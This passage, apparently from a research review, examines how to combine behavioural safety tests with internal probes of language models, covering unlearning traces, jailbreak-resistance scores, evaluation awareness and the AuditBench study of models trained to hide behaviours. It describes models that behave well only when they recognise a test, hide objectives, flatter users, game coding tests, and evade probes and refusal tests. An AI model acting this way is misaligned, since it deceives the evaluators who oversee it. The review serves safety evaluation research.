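| Trained on human preferences (DPO) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned with no safety data | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| The DPO model, tested on hostile prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The reported correlations range from 0.73 to 0.87, and all three scores rank the set-ups in the same order. This agreement is good, but it covers only three different models with the same base. The last row also shows that AQI depends heavily on the prompts, although the paper calls it "prompt-invariant".

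The cases where AQI and behaviour disagree are harder to interpret. When the DPO model was trained further on ordinary conversations, its G-Eval score barely changed (0.83 to 0.82), while AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68. Borah and colleagues see this as an early warning. It may be, but an intervention test or a later failure would have to confirm it. When they raised the temperature, which makes a model's replies more random, from 0.2 to 1.0, G-Eval fell from 0.82 to 0.42 and AQI only from 0.84 to 0.81. They count this stability as an advantage, but for a company that runs the model at a temperature of 1.0, it means that AQI barely reflects a large drop in the quality of the replies.

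A more basic problem is the choice of examples. The safe prompts are mostly general knowledge questions, such as the date of the Battle of Hastings, while the unsafe ones ask about things like sabotaging a car. A model could separate these by topic without any safety training. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that topic can create spurious groups. They also warn that the same AQI can mean different things in different models, so it can't be used as a sub-score for comparing models unless someone calibrates it for each one.

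Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, designed their score to allow comparisons between models. Their software feeds prewritten conversations to a model and never asks it to write a reply. Some conversations are harmless, some are jailbreak attempts, some repeat a bare harmful request, and some are the same jailbreak attempts with every reply replaced by a refusal. At each step, the software measures how sharply the activations turn away from the region that harmless conversations occupy, and then how much these angles differ between the kinds of conversation. The score is the average of two ratios:

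- the difference between jailbreaks and harmless conversations, divided by the difference between bare harmful requests and harmless conversations
- the smallest difference between jailbreaks and refusals at any stage, divided by the largest.

Lin and colleagues tested more than 40 models and compared the resulting ranking with the models' average results against 20 red-teaming strategies. The two rankings agreed far more than chance would explain, though a little less closely as they added models. The results for an individual model can still conflict sharply. One model averaged 80 out of 100 against the attacks, among the best in the study, but got 0.08 on the second ratio, where most models got between 0.3 and 0.7.

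The choice of conversations also affects how models rank. When Lin and colleagues switched between four sets of jailbreak conversations, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the resulting rankings was 0.54, which means that about 23% of model pairs swapped places.

Lin and colleagues report that computing the internal score takes less than 1% of the tokens and running time that red-teaming does. The saving in tokens is partly due to their counting the reading of an entire prompt as one token. The score would still take little enough computation to be useful during training, when a developer may want a reading every few hours. In about three quarters of the training runs in which they deliberately weakened a model's safety, the internal score changed before the behavioural measures did. When they strengthened safety, the score often changed before the refusal rate, but it gave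 almost no advance notice of changes in the rate of unsafe replies.

Agreement with an average is also weak support for a composite that takes the minimum, because a composite could predict a model's average perfectly and still miss a low score against one strategy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, averaged 79 against the red-teaming strategies but scored only 11 against one of them, an adaptive attack.

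*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) controls for topic by comparing 313 dangerous prompts with 320 harmless ones that contain alarming words. Just before the model replies, a technique called the Jacobian lens estimates which words each layer makes available for the model to say. The software counts how many of the top 100 words at each layer are on a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality. *SafetyAUC* is the AUROC of this count for telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance. *ComplAUC* is the same measure for words that suggest willingness to comply.

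| Model | SafetyAUC | ComplAUC | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.242 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL (extra safety training) | 0.976 | 0.503 | 34.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.662 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.497 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.597 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with refusal removed | 0.593 | 0.838 | 90.4% |

SafetyAUC clearly identifies the model whose refusals had been removed. It does not usefully rank the four models that score about 0.975, although their rates of harmful replies range from 2% to 35%. Across all six models, the rank correlation between a high SafetyAUC and a low rate of harmful replies is only 0.37.

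The SafeRL model has a high SafetyAUC but a harm rate of 35%. It may recognise danger and help anyway. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest instead that the grader misjudged it. Its developers trained it to avoid flat refusals, so it tells the user that the request is illegal and then suggests an alternative. The grader may have marked these longer answers as harmful. Someone could settle this by reading a sample of the answers. Until then, an evaluator shouldn't use the high SafetyAUC to dismiss the harm rate.

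Prosvirnin and colleagues say that passing the measure is "not a safety certification" and that a model that passes should go on to behavioural red-teaming. They also say that there is no universal pass mark, and that showing which layers cause refusal would require interventions.

### When outputs look forgotten

Developers sometimes want a trained model to forget part of its training data, such as private records or hazardous knowledge. The obvious test is whether the model still gives the old answers. Two studies from 2026 examine the internal representations of models that pass this test. They mostly cover image and tabular models, so they are only indirect evidence about large language models.

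Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used several methods to make image classifiers forget one of ten classes. For comparison, they trained ten models from scratch without that class. They measured how similarly two models internally arrange the images of the forgotten class, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. They also retrained the models on just five images of the class and counted the epochs (passes through those images) until accuracy on the class reached 90%.

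| Method | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Similarity to models trained without it | Epochs to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the class | 0% | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.63 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 25–35 (3 of 3) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 4–5 (3 of 3) |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | Never (0 of 3) |

All four methods look successful judging by their outputs, but they leave the model with different internal representations from one that never saw the class. SCRUB's models are even less similar to the comparison models than the original was before any forgetting (0.58). POUR-D and SSD recovered the class much faster than models that had never learned it, which suggests they retained some knowledge of it. SCRUB was faster still, but by then its accuracy on the other nine classes had dropped to zero, so its speed is weaker evidence of retained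 knowledge.

Similarity to the comparison models did not predict recovery, though. POUR-D was the most similar, yet it recovered faster than SSD. Amnesiac was by far the least similar and never recovered the class, although it still classified the other images well. Low similarity shows that a model's internal representations are unusual, but not necessarily that the forgotten data has left a trace. It also doesn't show whether a small change would bring the knowledge back; the relearning test is the evidence for that.

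*RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) tested four forgetting methods on small classifiers, using ten tabular datasets on subjects such as income and heart disease. Each method was applied to 1%, 5% or 10% of the records, which makes 12 combinations. On average all the methods passed the output tests, including one in which an attacker tries to guess whether a record was in the training data. The paper also compared each model's activations with those of a model trained without the records. In all 12 combinations the forgotten records matched less well than the records the model was supposed to keep, and in 10 the difference was statistically significant. A fifth method left similar traces.

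These traces are tiny, with an average difference of 0.001 to 0.005 in a similarity that can be at most 1. They also depend on the statistical method. Cosma and Finke use the median of the kept records as their baseline. With the mean and a simpler significance test, the number of significant combinations drops from 12 to 3, and the difference changes sign in 5 combinations. Cosma and Finke say they have not demonstrated an exploitable risk when outsiders can see only the classifier's outputs.

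Their results for faces are more worrying. They trained a model to classify gender from photographs and then tried to make it forget particular people. They measured how close each forgotten photograph was to its nearest neighbour among the kept ones, as a percentile where 0.50 is what they expect if the model has no special memory of it. Before forgetting, the average was between 0.73 and 0.94. Two of the four methods left it between 0.70 and 0.91. They hadn't trained the model to identify people, so a test of its gender predictions would be unlikely to reveal the remaining memory. If a company gives customers access to the activations, the customers might be able to re-identify someone.

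### Alarming signals that change nothing

A representational test can also raise a false alarm. In the *Silent Alarm* results, Gemma 2 9B has a ComplAUC of 0.662, so words that suggest compliance are more common on dangerous prompts than on harmless ones. But it refuses 96% of the dangerous prompts and has the lowest rate of harmful replies of the six models. Prosvirnin and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary of polite refusals, in which a model offers to help with something else. If an evaluator used 1 minus ComplAUC as a sub-score, Gemma would get 0.34 and Qwen3-8B 0.76. With a pass mark of 0.60 on the minimum, Gemma would fail on this sub-score and Qwen3-8B would pass, although Qwen3-8B gives three times as many harmful replies.

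Another example is storing models in a compressed, 4-bit form, which makes them cheaper to run. In Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, compression lowered an internal measure that combines danger recognition and unwillingness to comply. The rate of harmful replies fell slightly in two of the models and did not rise in the third. The drop in the internal measure may reflect a weakness that these 313 prompts did not expose, or it may be unimportant.

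The percentile from *RULER* can mislead in the same way. On the breast cancer data it was about 0.60, but models trained without the records gave similar values, so the figure reflects how the data is arranged rather than anything the model remembers. Without those comparison models, Cosma and Finke could easily have mistaken the 0.60 for a failure to forget.

When a composite score takes the minimum, a false alarm on one axis is enough to reject a sound model. But an internal signal can be a real warning even when it has no visible effect on behaviour. The altered versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen had such a signal. On harmful requests, their middle layers looked like those of an openly harmful model, while their answers stayed safe. A small push in the relevant direction produced harmful answers and a random push did not, which distinguished the signal from a false alarm.

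## Combining behavioural and representational evidence

An evaluator may have both a refusal rate and a probe result for the same model. How to combine them depends on how they are related.

| Relation | Example | How to combine the results |
|---|---|---|
| Both are evidence about one property | A behaviour test and a probe both look for the same hidden flaw | Estimate one probability from both |
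| The system needs two properties | A model with published weights must refuse harmful requests and keep refusing after small internal changes | Take the minimum |
| One result shows whether to trust the other | The activations show that the model recognises a test | Correct the doubtful result or withhold it |

How behavioural and representational evidence relate depends partly on how the model is released. A model with published weights needs to resist internal changes, which an intervention test measures, but for a model behind a chat service, the same test is only evidence about how easily a clever prompt might break its refusals.

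### Pooling evidence about one property

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model has a hidden flaw, such as writing insecure code when it sees a certain phrase. About 10% of models like this one have the flaw. The evaluator has already tried a behaviour test and a probe on models known to have or lack the flaw. A model passes the probe if the probe raises no alarm.

| | Pass the behaviour test | Pass the probe |
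|---|---|---|
| Sound models | 99% | 95% |
| Flawed models | 80% | 30% |

The new model passes both. To work out how likely it is to be flawed, it helps to imagine 1,000 such models:

1. 100 are flawed and 900 are sound.
2. 80 of the flawed models and 891 of the sound ones pass the behaviour test. A model that passes has an 8.2% chance of being flawed (80 out of 971).
3. If the two tests make unrelated errors, 24 of those 80 flawed models and about 846 of the 891 sound ones also pass the probe. The chance of a flaw is now 2.8% (24 out of 870).

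The last step may be too optimistic. Perhaps the evaluator measured the 30% on flawed models that were easy to detect, and flawed models that pass a behaviour test usually pass the probe too, say 90% of the time. Then 72 of the 80 pass both, and the chance of a flaw is 7.8%, so the probe has added almost nothing.

The minimum of the two scores does not reflect this difference. If the model scores 0.97 on the behaviour test and 0.96 on the probe, the minimum is 0.96 whether the chance of a flaw is 2.8% or 7.8%. The mean has the same problem, because it also leaves out how often flawed models pass both tests.

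The evaluator doesn't always need to know that overlap exactly. If a 5% chance of a flaw is acceptable, the model qualifies as long as fewer than about 56% of the flawed models that pass the behaviour test also pass the probe. The evaluator can estimate this share by running both tests on the same flawed models and counting how many pass both. For models built to evade detection, the share may be close to 100%, since the altered versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen passed both a refusal test and a probe.

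The evaluator can enter the pooled estimate in the score profile as a single sub-score, which the composite then compares with the sub-scores on the other axes.

Real figures for such a calculation are hard to get. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes an attempt in which two of the six reviewers asked, for each claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found that the likelihoods were "highly subjective" and that the pieces of evidence overlapped. Most of the disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to deployment, which the formula doesn't settle.

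The reviewers therefore used verbal grades. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They gave the same two grades for situational awareness. They valued the exercise for making them examine the evidence from several angles, but did not find its outputs directly useful.

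All of that evidence was behavioural, so the difficulty arises even without adding representational evidence. A probe might overlap less with the behaviour tests than they do with one another, but someone would still have to estimate how often flawed models pass it. Different tests can also share the same errors. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that the AI evaluators for that model came largely from its own model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

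When the likelihoods are this uncertain, a range represents the evidence better than a single figure. A decision-maker learns more from "between 3% and 8%, depending on how much the tests overlap" than from either number alone.

### Why AUROC and a refusal rate have no common unit

A refusal rate measures the model's behaviour as the share of requests it refuses. AUROC measures how well a probe separates harmful from harmless prompts, as the share of harmful-harmless pairs that the probe ranks correctly. A refusal rate of 0.50 means that the model fails to refuse half of the harmful requests, whereas an AUROC of 0.50 means that the probe does no better than chance. The model could still refuse all of the harmful requests or none of them.

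AUROC also depends on how closely the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones, so it can fall even when the model and its answers to harmful requests have not changed.

Rescaling the AUROC doesn't make it comparable to a refusal rate. Doubling it and subtracting 1 puts guessing at 0 and perfect separation at 1, but there is still no reason why 0.90 on this scale should be as good as refusing 90% of harmful requests. The refusal rate describes a model and the AUROC describes an instrument, which adds to the usual problems of choosing a scale for any two axes.

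A higher internal score may not be safer. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that runs behavioural tests and internal diagnostics on the same models. It reports that robustness suffers when a model separates safe and harmful content either too little or too much. On such a measure, 0.95 could be worse than 0.80, and neither a mean nor a minimum accounts for this.

Separate pass marks avoid the need for a common unit. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, propose a trial scheme of this kind for claims such as "the model reliably refuses detailed help with making bioweapons". Besides refusal statistics, the developer would supply three pieces of internal evidence, each with its own floor:

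- A probe must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95 on new examples.
- Disabling the components that supposedly produce refusals must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training must show that the relevant structure emerged during that training.

An outside verifier would repeat the measurements on secure hardware and publish the outcome even if they failed.

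The AUROC floor looks too low. If the probe's outputs for harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A floor on the share of flawed cases caught at a stated false-alarm rate would be easier to interpret and would also provide the figures needed for pooling.

### When the system needs both properties

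The minimum fits when behaviour and internal structure are separate requirements. For a developer about to publish the weights of the altered Gemma, its perfect refusal rate is no compensation for scoring 0.46 against targeted internal changes, and 0.46 is the right summary. (If either property alone would prevent the harm, the larger number would be right instead.)

Making a model forget data can also involve two requirements, one for its outputs and one for its internal representations. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, combine them with a harmonic mean. They used several methods to make an image classifier forget 100 of its 1,000 classes, and compared each result with a model retrained without those classes.

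Their output score uses four sets of images: forgotten and kept classes, each with images from training and new ones. For each set they take 1 minus the gap in accuracy between the two models, and then multiply the four figures. Their representation score multiplies two figures:

- how similarly the two models internally arrange images from other collections
- 1 minus the gap in accuracy when a simple classifier sorts those images by the models' internal representations.

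| Method | Output score | Representation score | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUCK | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Further training on kept data | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| SCRUB | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| No forgetting at all | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

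Kim and colleagues do not give the minimum or the scores in the last row, but both follow from their formulas and measurements.

In the last row, the original model, which has forgotten nothing, gets a higher representation score than contrastive unlearning or SCRUB. This happens because the retrained model is very similar to the original, since the 900 remaining classes include many objects that resemble the missing ones. The representation score therefore can't show on its own that a model has forgotten anything, and the original model's harmonic mean is low only because its output score is low.

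The harmonic mean also gives two opposite failures almost the same score, 0.08 and 0.09. Gradient ascent made the model forget nearly everything, including the classes it was meant to keep, on which its accuracy fell to 11%. The untouched model still recognises all the classes it was meant to forget. The minimum does not distinguish these failures any better.

Kim and colleagues then made the test harder by choosing classes to forget that resemble the images used for comparison, so that real forgetting should change the representations more. As the number of forgotten classes rose from 100 to 300, the output scores of DUCK and pseudo-labelling stayed high while their representation scores fell. Even in the easier test, every method left the model more similar to the original than to the retrained one, apparently because most of them mainly change the final layer.

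They advise looking at both scores separately as well as at their harmonic mean, which seems right. Whether the second score is required depends on how the model is used. A company that shows customers only the predicted label may only need the outputs to be right. If it reuses the inner layers in other products, it needs good scores on both.

### When one result shows whether to trust the other

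A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Its measured refusal rate is then accurate for tests but overstates how often the model would refuse in real use. As with sandbagging, neither the mean nor the minimum can correct this. Evidence that the model recognises the test is a reason to doubt its refusal rate, rather than a safety failure in itself.

An evaluator with access to the activations can measure how much the recognition matters:

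1. Find a direction in the activations that separates prompts that look like tests from prompts that look like real use.
2. Suppress that direction while the model takes the behaviour test again.
3. Compare the results with the original ones, and with those after a random change of the same size, since any large change might disrupt the model.

Anthropic has suppressed several Claude models' recognition that they are being tested. In Claude Opus 4.6, this led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, according to thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Claude Mythos Preview became more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but suppression had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, notes on that model's system card. In the later Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deceptive behaviour more than in any earlier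 model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model.

Each axis therefore needs its own correction, because a single discount for "test awareness" would be wrong for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview's misuse results need more adjustment than its deception results, while Opus 4.7's deception results are the ones to distrust.

Using the amount of recognition as a sub-score would be worse still. Suppose Models D and E each refuse 97% of harmful requests.

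| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in the ordinary test | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Share of test prompts it recognises as tests | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with recognition suppressed | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Minimum of ordinary refusal and (1 − recognition) | 0.57 | 0.90 |

D often recognises tests, but it behaves almost the same when it doesn't. E recognises few tests and behaves much worse when it doesn't recognise one. The minimum in the last row ranks E far ahead of D. Replacing each refusal rate with the rate measured while recognition is suppressed (0.96 for D and 0.88 for E) puts D first. These figures are estimates, since some recognition may survive the suppression.

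More recent system cards give more information about whether models recognise tests than about how that recognition affects their behaviour. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internal states during automated audits. The investigator linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the source of these figures, objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

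The objection matters because the rate of good behaviour without recognition could fall anywhere in a wide range. Suppose a model behaves well in 95% of audit transcripts and recognition shapes a choice in 43%. Without recognition, the rate could be as low as 52%, if recognition caused the good behaviour in all of those transcripts, or as high as 95%, if it caused none of it. A suppression test on the same audits would narrow this range. Until someone runs one, it is better to mark the sub-score as undetermined than to enter it as 0.95.

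If one sub-score is undetermined, a system still fails under the minimum rule when another sub-score is below its pass mark. Otherwise, evaluators cannot reach a verdict until they resolve the undetermined one, as with any missing result.

Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, have built a full procedure with such an outcome. Their subject is not safety but whether a model that understands new combinations of familiar words, such as "Mary loves John" after "John loves Mary", does so by internally tracking who does what to whom. As with a safety probe, a readable signal need not be one the model uses. The procedure returns one of four verdicts:

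- **Unsupported.** There is no stable sign of the representation.
- **Present-only.** A probe can read it, but there is too little evidence that the model uses it.
- **Causal-use.** A probe can read it, and changing it alters the output more than matched control changes do.
- **Undetermined.** Too much evidence is missing, the two leading verdicts score within 0.10 of each other, or the validity checks fail or conflict.

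Cao and Wang average some measurements within each type of evidence, but a high average can't make up for a failed check. For example, a causal verdict also requires that the altered activations stay realistic and that the effect appears on the particular sentences where the explanation predicts it. Correct behaviour counts for at most 4% of the decision weight. It shows that there is something to explain, but a model can get the right answers in ways other than the one the explanation proposes.

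They tried the procedure on 41 cases where they knew whether the model used the signal.

| Rule | False causal verdicts in 34 cases where the signal was unused |
|---|---|
| Treat any readable signal as used | 13 |
| Accept any intervention that has an effect | 7 |
| Full procedure | 1 |

The full procedure also identified all seven cases of real use and returned "undetermined" for six of the 41. It is weaker at distinguishing a signal that is merely present from one that the model uses. On other control models, it recognised only one of two present-only cases for one explanation and one of three for another. The models were small and the sentences artificial, so the error rates may not carry over to safety tests of large models. The rules of setting the checks before seeing the results and allowing the procedure to return no verdict carry over more easily.

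### When the two results disagree

The figures from the pooling example also give the chance of a flaw for each pattern of results, if the errors are unrelated.

| Behaviour test | Probe | Share of models | Chance of a flaw | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | No alarm | 87.0% | 2.8% | Run an intervention test |
| Pass | Alarm | 10.1% | 56% | Hold the release and investigate the alarm |
| Fail | No alarm | 1.5% | 41% | Check the failed replies, then look for the cause |
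| Fail | Alarm | 1.4% | 97% | Repair the model and repeat both tests |

**The model passes both tests.** This is the most common pattern and the easiest to over-interpret, so the next step is an intervention test, which can expose weaknesses that both static tests miss. If the stakes are low and outsiders can't access the model's internals, the evaluator may reasonably skip the intervention test and report the range of 3% to 8%.

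**When only the probe raises an alarm**, the chance of a flaw is 56%, which is far too high to ignore, but it falls to 15% if flawed models that pass the behaviour test also pass the probe 90% of the time. The evaluator can first repeat the probe on fresh prompts, including harmless ones on the same topics. If the alarm persists, the evaluator can then push the activations along the probe's direction, with a push in a random direction for comparison, and repeat the behaviour test while suppressing the model's recognition of tests. If bad behaviour appears only after the targeted push, or only when the model no longer recognises the test, a false alarm is much less likely.

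**Only the behaviour test fails.** The 41% is the chance that the model has this particular hidden flaw, not the chance that it is unsafe. A model that gives working instructions for a weapon has failed, and a clean probe result is no reason to raise its score. The evaluator should read the failed replies in case the judge marked refusals as harmful. If the replies are harmful, training a new probe on them can show whether the activations contained a warning that the old probe missed.

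**Both fail.** The developer can reject this model without an aggregator. The two tests may have found different problems, so one repair may not fix both. If retraining removes the bad replies but the model still fails the representational test, it has moved to the second row of the table, and the developer can't yet call it repaired.

### Should a fallible probe have a veto?

The minimum gives every probe in the composite a veto, whether the probe is usually right or usually wrong.

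In the pooling example, 80 flawed and 891 sound models pass the behaviour test. A veto then stops 56 of the flawed models and about 45 of the sound ones. The veto is worth using if approving a flawed model does at least 0.8 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. If the probe misses 90% of these flawed models, the veto stops only 8 of them but still rejects about 45 sound ones, so approving a flawed model would have to do at least about 5.6 times as much harm.

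For severe and irreversible harm, even 5.6 is easy to justify. But false alarms accumulate across probes just as they do across behaviour tests, and ten such probes with unrelated errors would stop about 40% of sound models. Developers facing that many false alarms will probably start to ignore alarms or loosen the thresholds.

A temporary veto, which blocks the release until a further test confirms or dismisses the alarm, is often the better choice. Suppose the further test is an intervention test that detects 80% of the flawed models and wrongly fails 10% of the sound ones. Of the 56 flawed and 45 sound models on hold, it would reject about 45 flawed and 4 or 5 sound ones. About 40 sound models would then be released, along with 11 flawed ones. This may be acceptable for a chat service that the developer can switch off, but it may not be for published weights, where the hold should probably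 last until someone can explain the alarm.

Before giving a probe either kind of veto, the evaluator should know its false-alarm rate on safe models similar to the one under test. An internal measure can give a well-behaved model a failing score, as Gemma 2 9B shows. The developer should also keep the probe out of training, because using it as a training target can make it less informative.

### What internal evidence adds in practice

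In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal tools improve an investigation. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with various tools and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

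| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes varied text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus an internal change meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools worked entirely through prompts. The effect of the internal tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model. When they taught the behaviour through documents describing it and trained the model only lightly against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When they trained harder against confessing, the internal tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

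The investigator failed to use some of the useful evidence. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results, the output of an internal tool referred to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. The honesty change harmed the investigation, because models with the change often falsely confessed to misbehaviour and the investigator pursued those false leads. An evaluator who counted those confessions as evidence would add noise to the combined result.

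Access to a model's internals has also helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a tool that breaks activations into interpretable features, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. But the investigator also found it in 15 runs with each of two prompt-based tools, so access to the internals was not essential.

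These results come from searches for an unknown behaviour, so they are weaker evidence about a probe that looks for one known property and has a measured error rate, which is the usual case in a composite score. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model by current standards, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same internal evidence.

Adding internal evidence can also make a report look better supported than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had an AI auditor write ten reports on each of 60 passages from AI policy documents, each time with a different package of evidence. Some packages contained notes on the passage, some contained data from inside another language model as it read the passage, and some contained both. In a control, the internal data came from the model reading a different passage. Human reviewers scored four of the ten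 versions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal data | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

The combined package made the reports slightly more useful, but it contained about seven times as many items as the notes alone, so the gain may not come from combining the two kinds of evidence. Misuse of evidence also rose in all 60 cases.

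The most worrying result comes from the control, where the auditor cited irrelevant internal data nearly as often as relevant data (9.65 citations per report against 10.13). Reviewers gave 39 of the 60 control reports at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, which means these reports were mostly right about the passage but cited evidence that had nothing to do with it. Only three of them warned that the evidence was weak.

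Reading a policy passage hardly requires another model's activations, so the study is a poor guide to how useful internal data can be in a safety test. Its control is still well worth copying: an evaluator can replace a model's probe results with those of a different model and ask for the verdict again. If the verdict is the same whether the probe results are clean or alarming, the internal evidence isn't affecting it.

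### The dispute over behavioural assurance

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot verify some of the claims that governments now ask developers to support. They examined 21 laws, frameworks and recommendations, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB-53. Many of these call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, resists loss of human control, or can't cause a catastrophe. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, or put bounds on how biased it is. But they object to using the tests to show that something is absent, because a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none.

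In the pooling example, this corresponds to flawed models passing as often as sound ones. The chance of a flaw then stays at 10% after a pass, however many prompts the evaluator uses.

The opposing argument is that internal methods are not ready to take over, and Seth and Sankarapu largely agree. They acknowledge that single techniques can be brittle, that outside verifiers rarely have the necessary access, and that the secure hardware they propose can handle models of 7 to 70 billion parameters but not yet the largest. They therefore want a voluntary trial rather than a legal requirement.

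But they think the strongest objection is that a probe result can be perfectly reproducible and still have nothing to do with what makes the model safe, so regulators would replace one weak form of assurance with another. They would therefore require the probe, the intervention and the before-and-after comparison to agree. As in the pooling example, this helps only to the extent that the three make different errors, and nobody has yet measured how far these methods do.

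The evidence on which approach finds more is mixed. Seth and Sankarapu cite an exercise in which teams with interpretability tools were better at finding a hidden objective than a team without them. But that team also lacked access to the data, so the tools may not explain the difference. *AuditBench* supports the opposite conclusion, since its best tools used only prompts. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if trials showed that internal evidence distinguishes aligned from misaligned models no better than well-designed behavioural tests do. *AuditBench* provides some evidence of this, but it did not test the three methods they propose, and its models may be easier to expose than one that developed a hidden objective by itself.

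Absence is also hard to establish from internal evidence. Cao and Wang searched for one type of explanation among 36 candidates in three classes and found none that passed. They limit their negative conclusion to those three classes because they did not test other mechanisms. A search for hidden objectives has the same limit. A probe for deception may detect nothing in a model whose objective takes a form that the probe's training examples did not cover.

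Seth and Sankarapu are right that behavioural tests can't verify that a flaw is absent. Present internal methods can't either, but a test can still provide evidence without verifying the claim. Passing a behavioural test that catches 20% of flawed models, as in the example, lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 8.2%. Passing one that catches 90% lowers it to 1.1%. Evaluators mainly lack a reliable catch rate for capable models that are trying to hide something.

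*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly argues, from the experience of other industries, that black-box behavioural tests alone cannot justify a decision with such high stakes. While internal methods mature, it still seems reasonable to rely mainly on behavioural tests, with probes used to raise alarms, for a chat service that the developer can monitor and withdraw. The case for doing so weakens as the possible harm becomes more severe and irreversible.

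In either case the developer can word the claim to match the evidence. No current test can support the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A developer could defend the claim that a named set of tests found none in this model, and that the same tests find 60% of the hidden objectives planted in comparable models. If 10% of such models have a hidden objective and the tests rarely raise false alarms, the chance that this model has one is about 4%.
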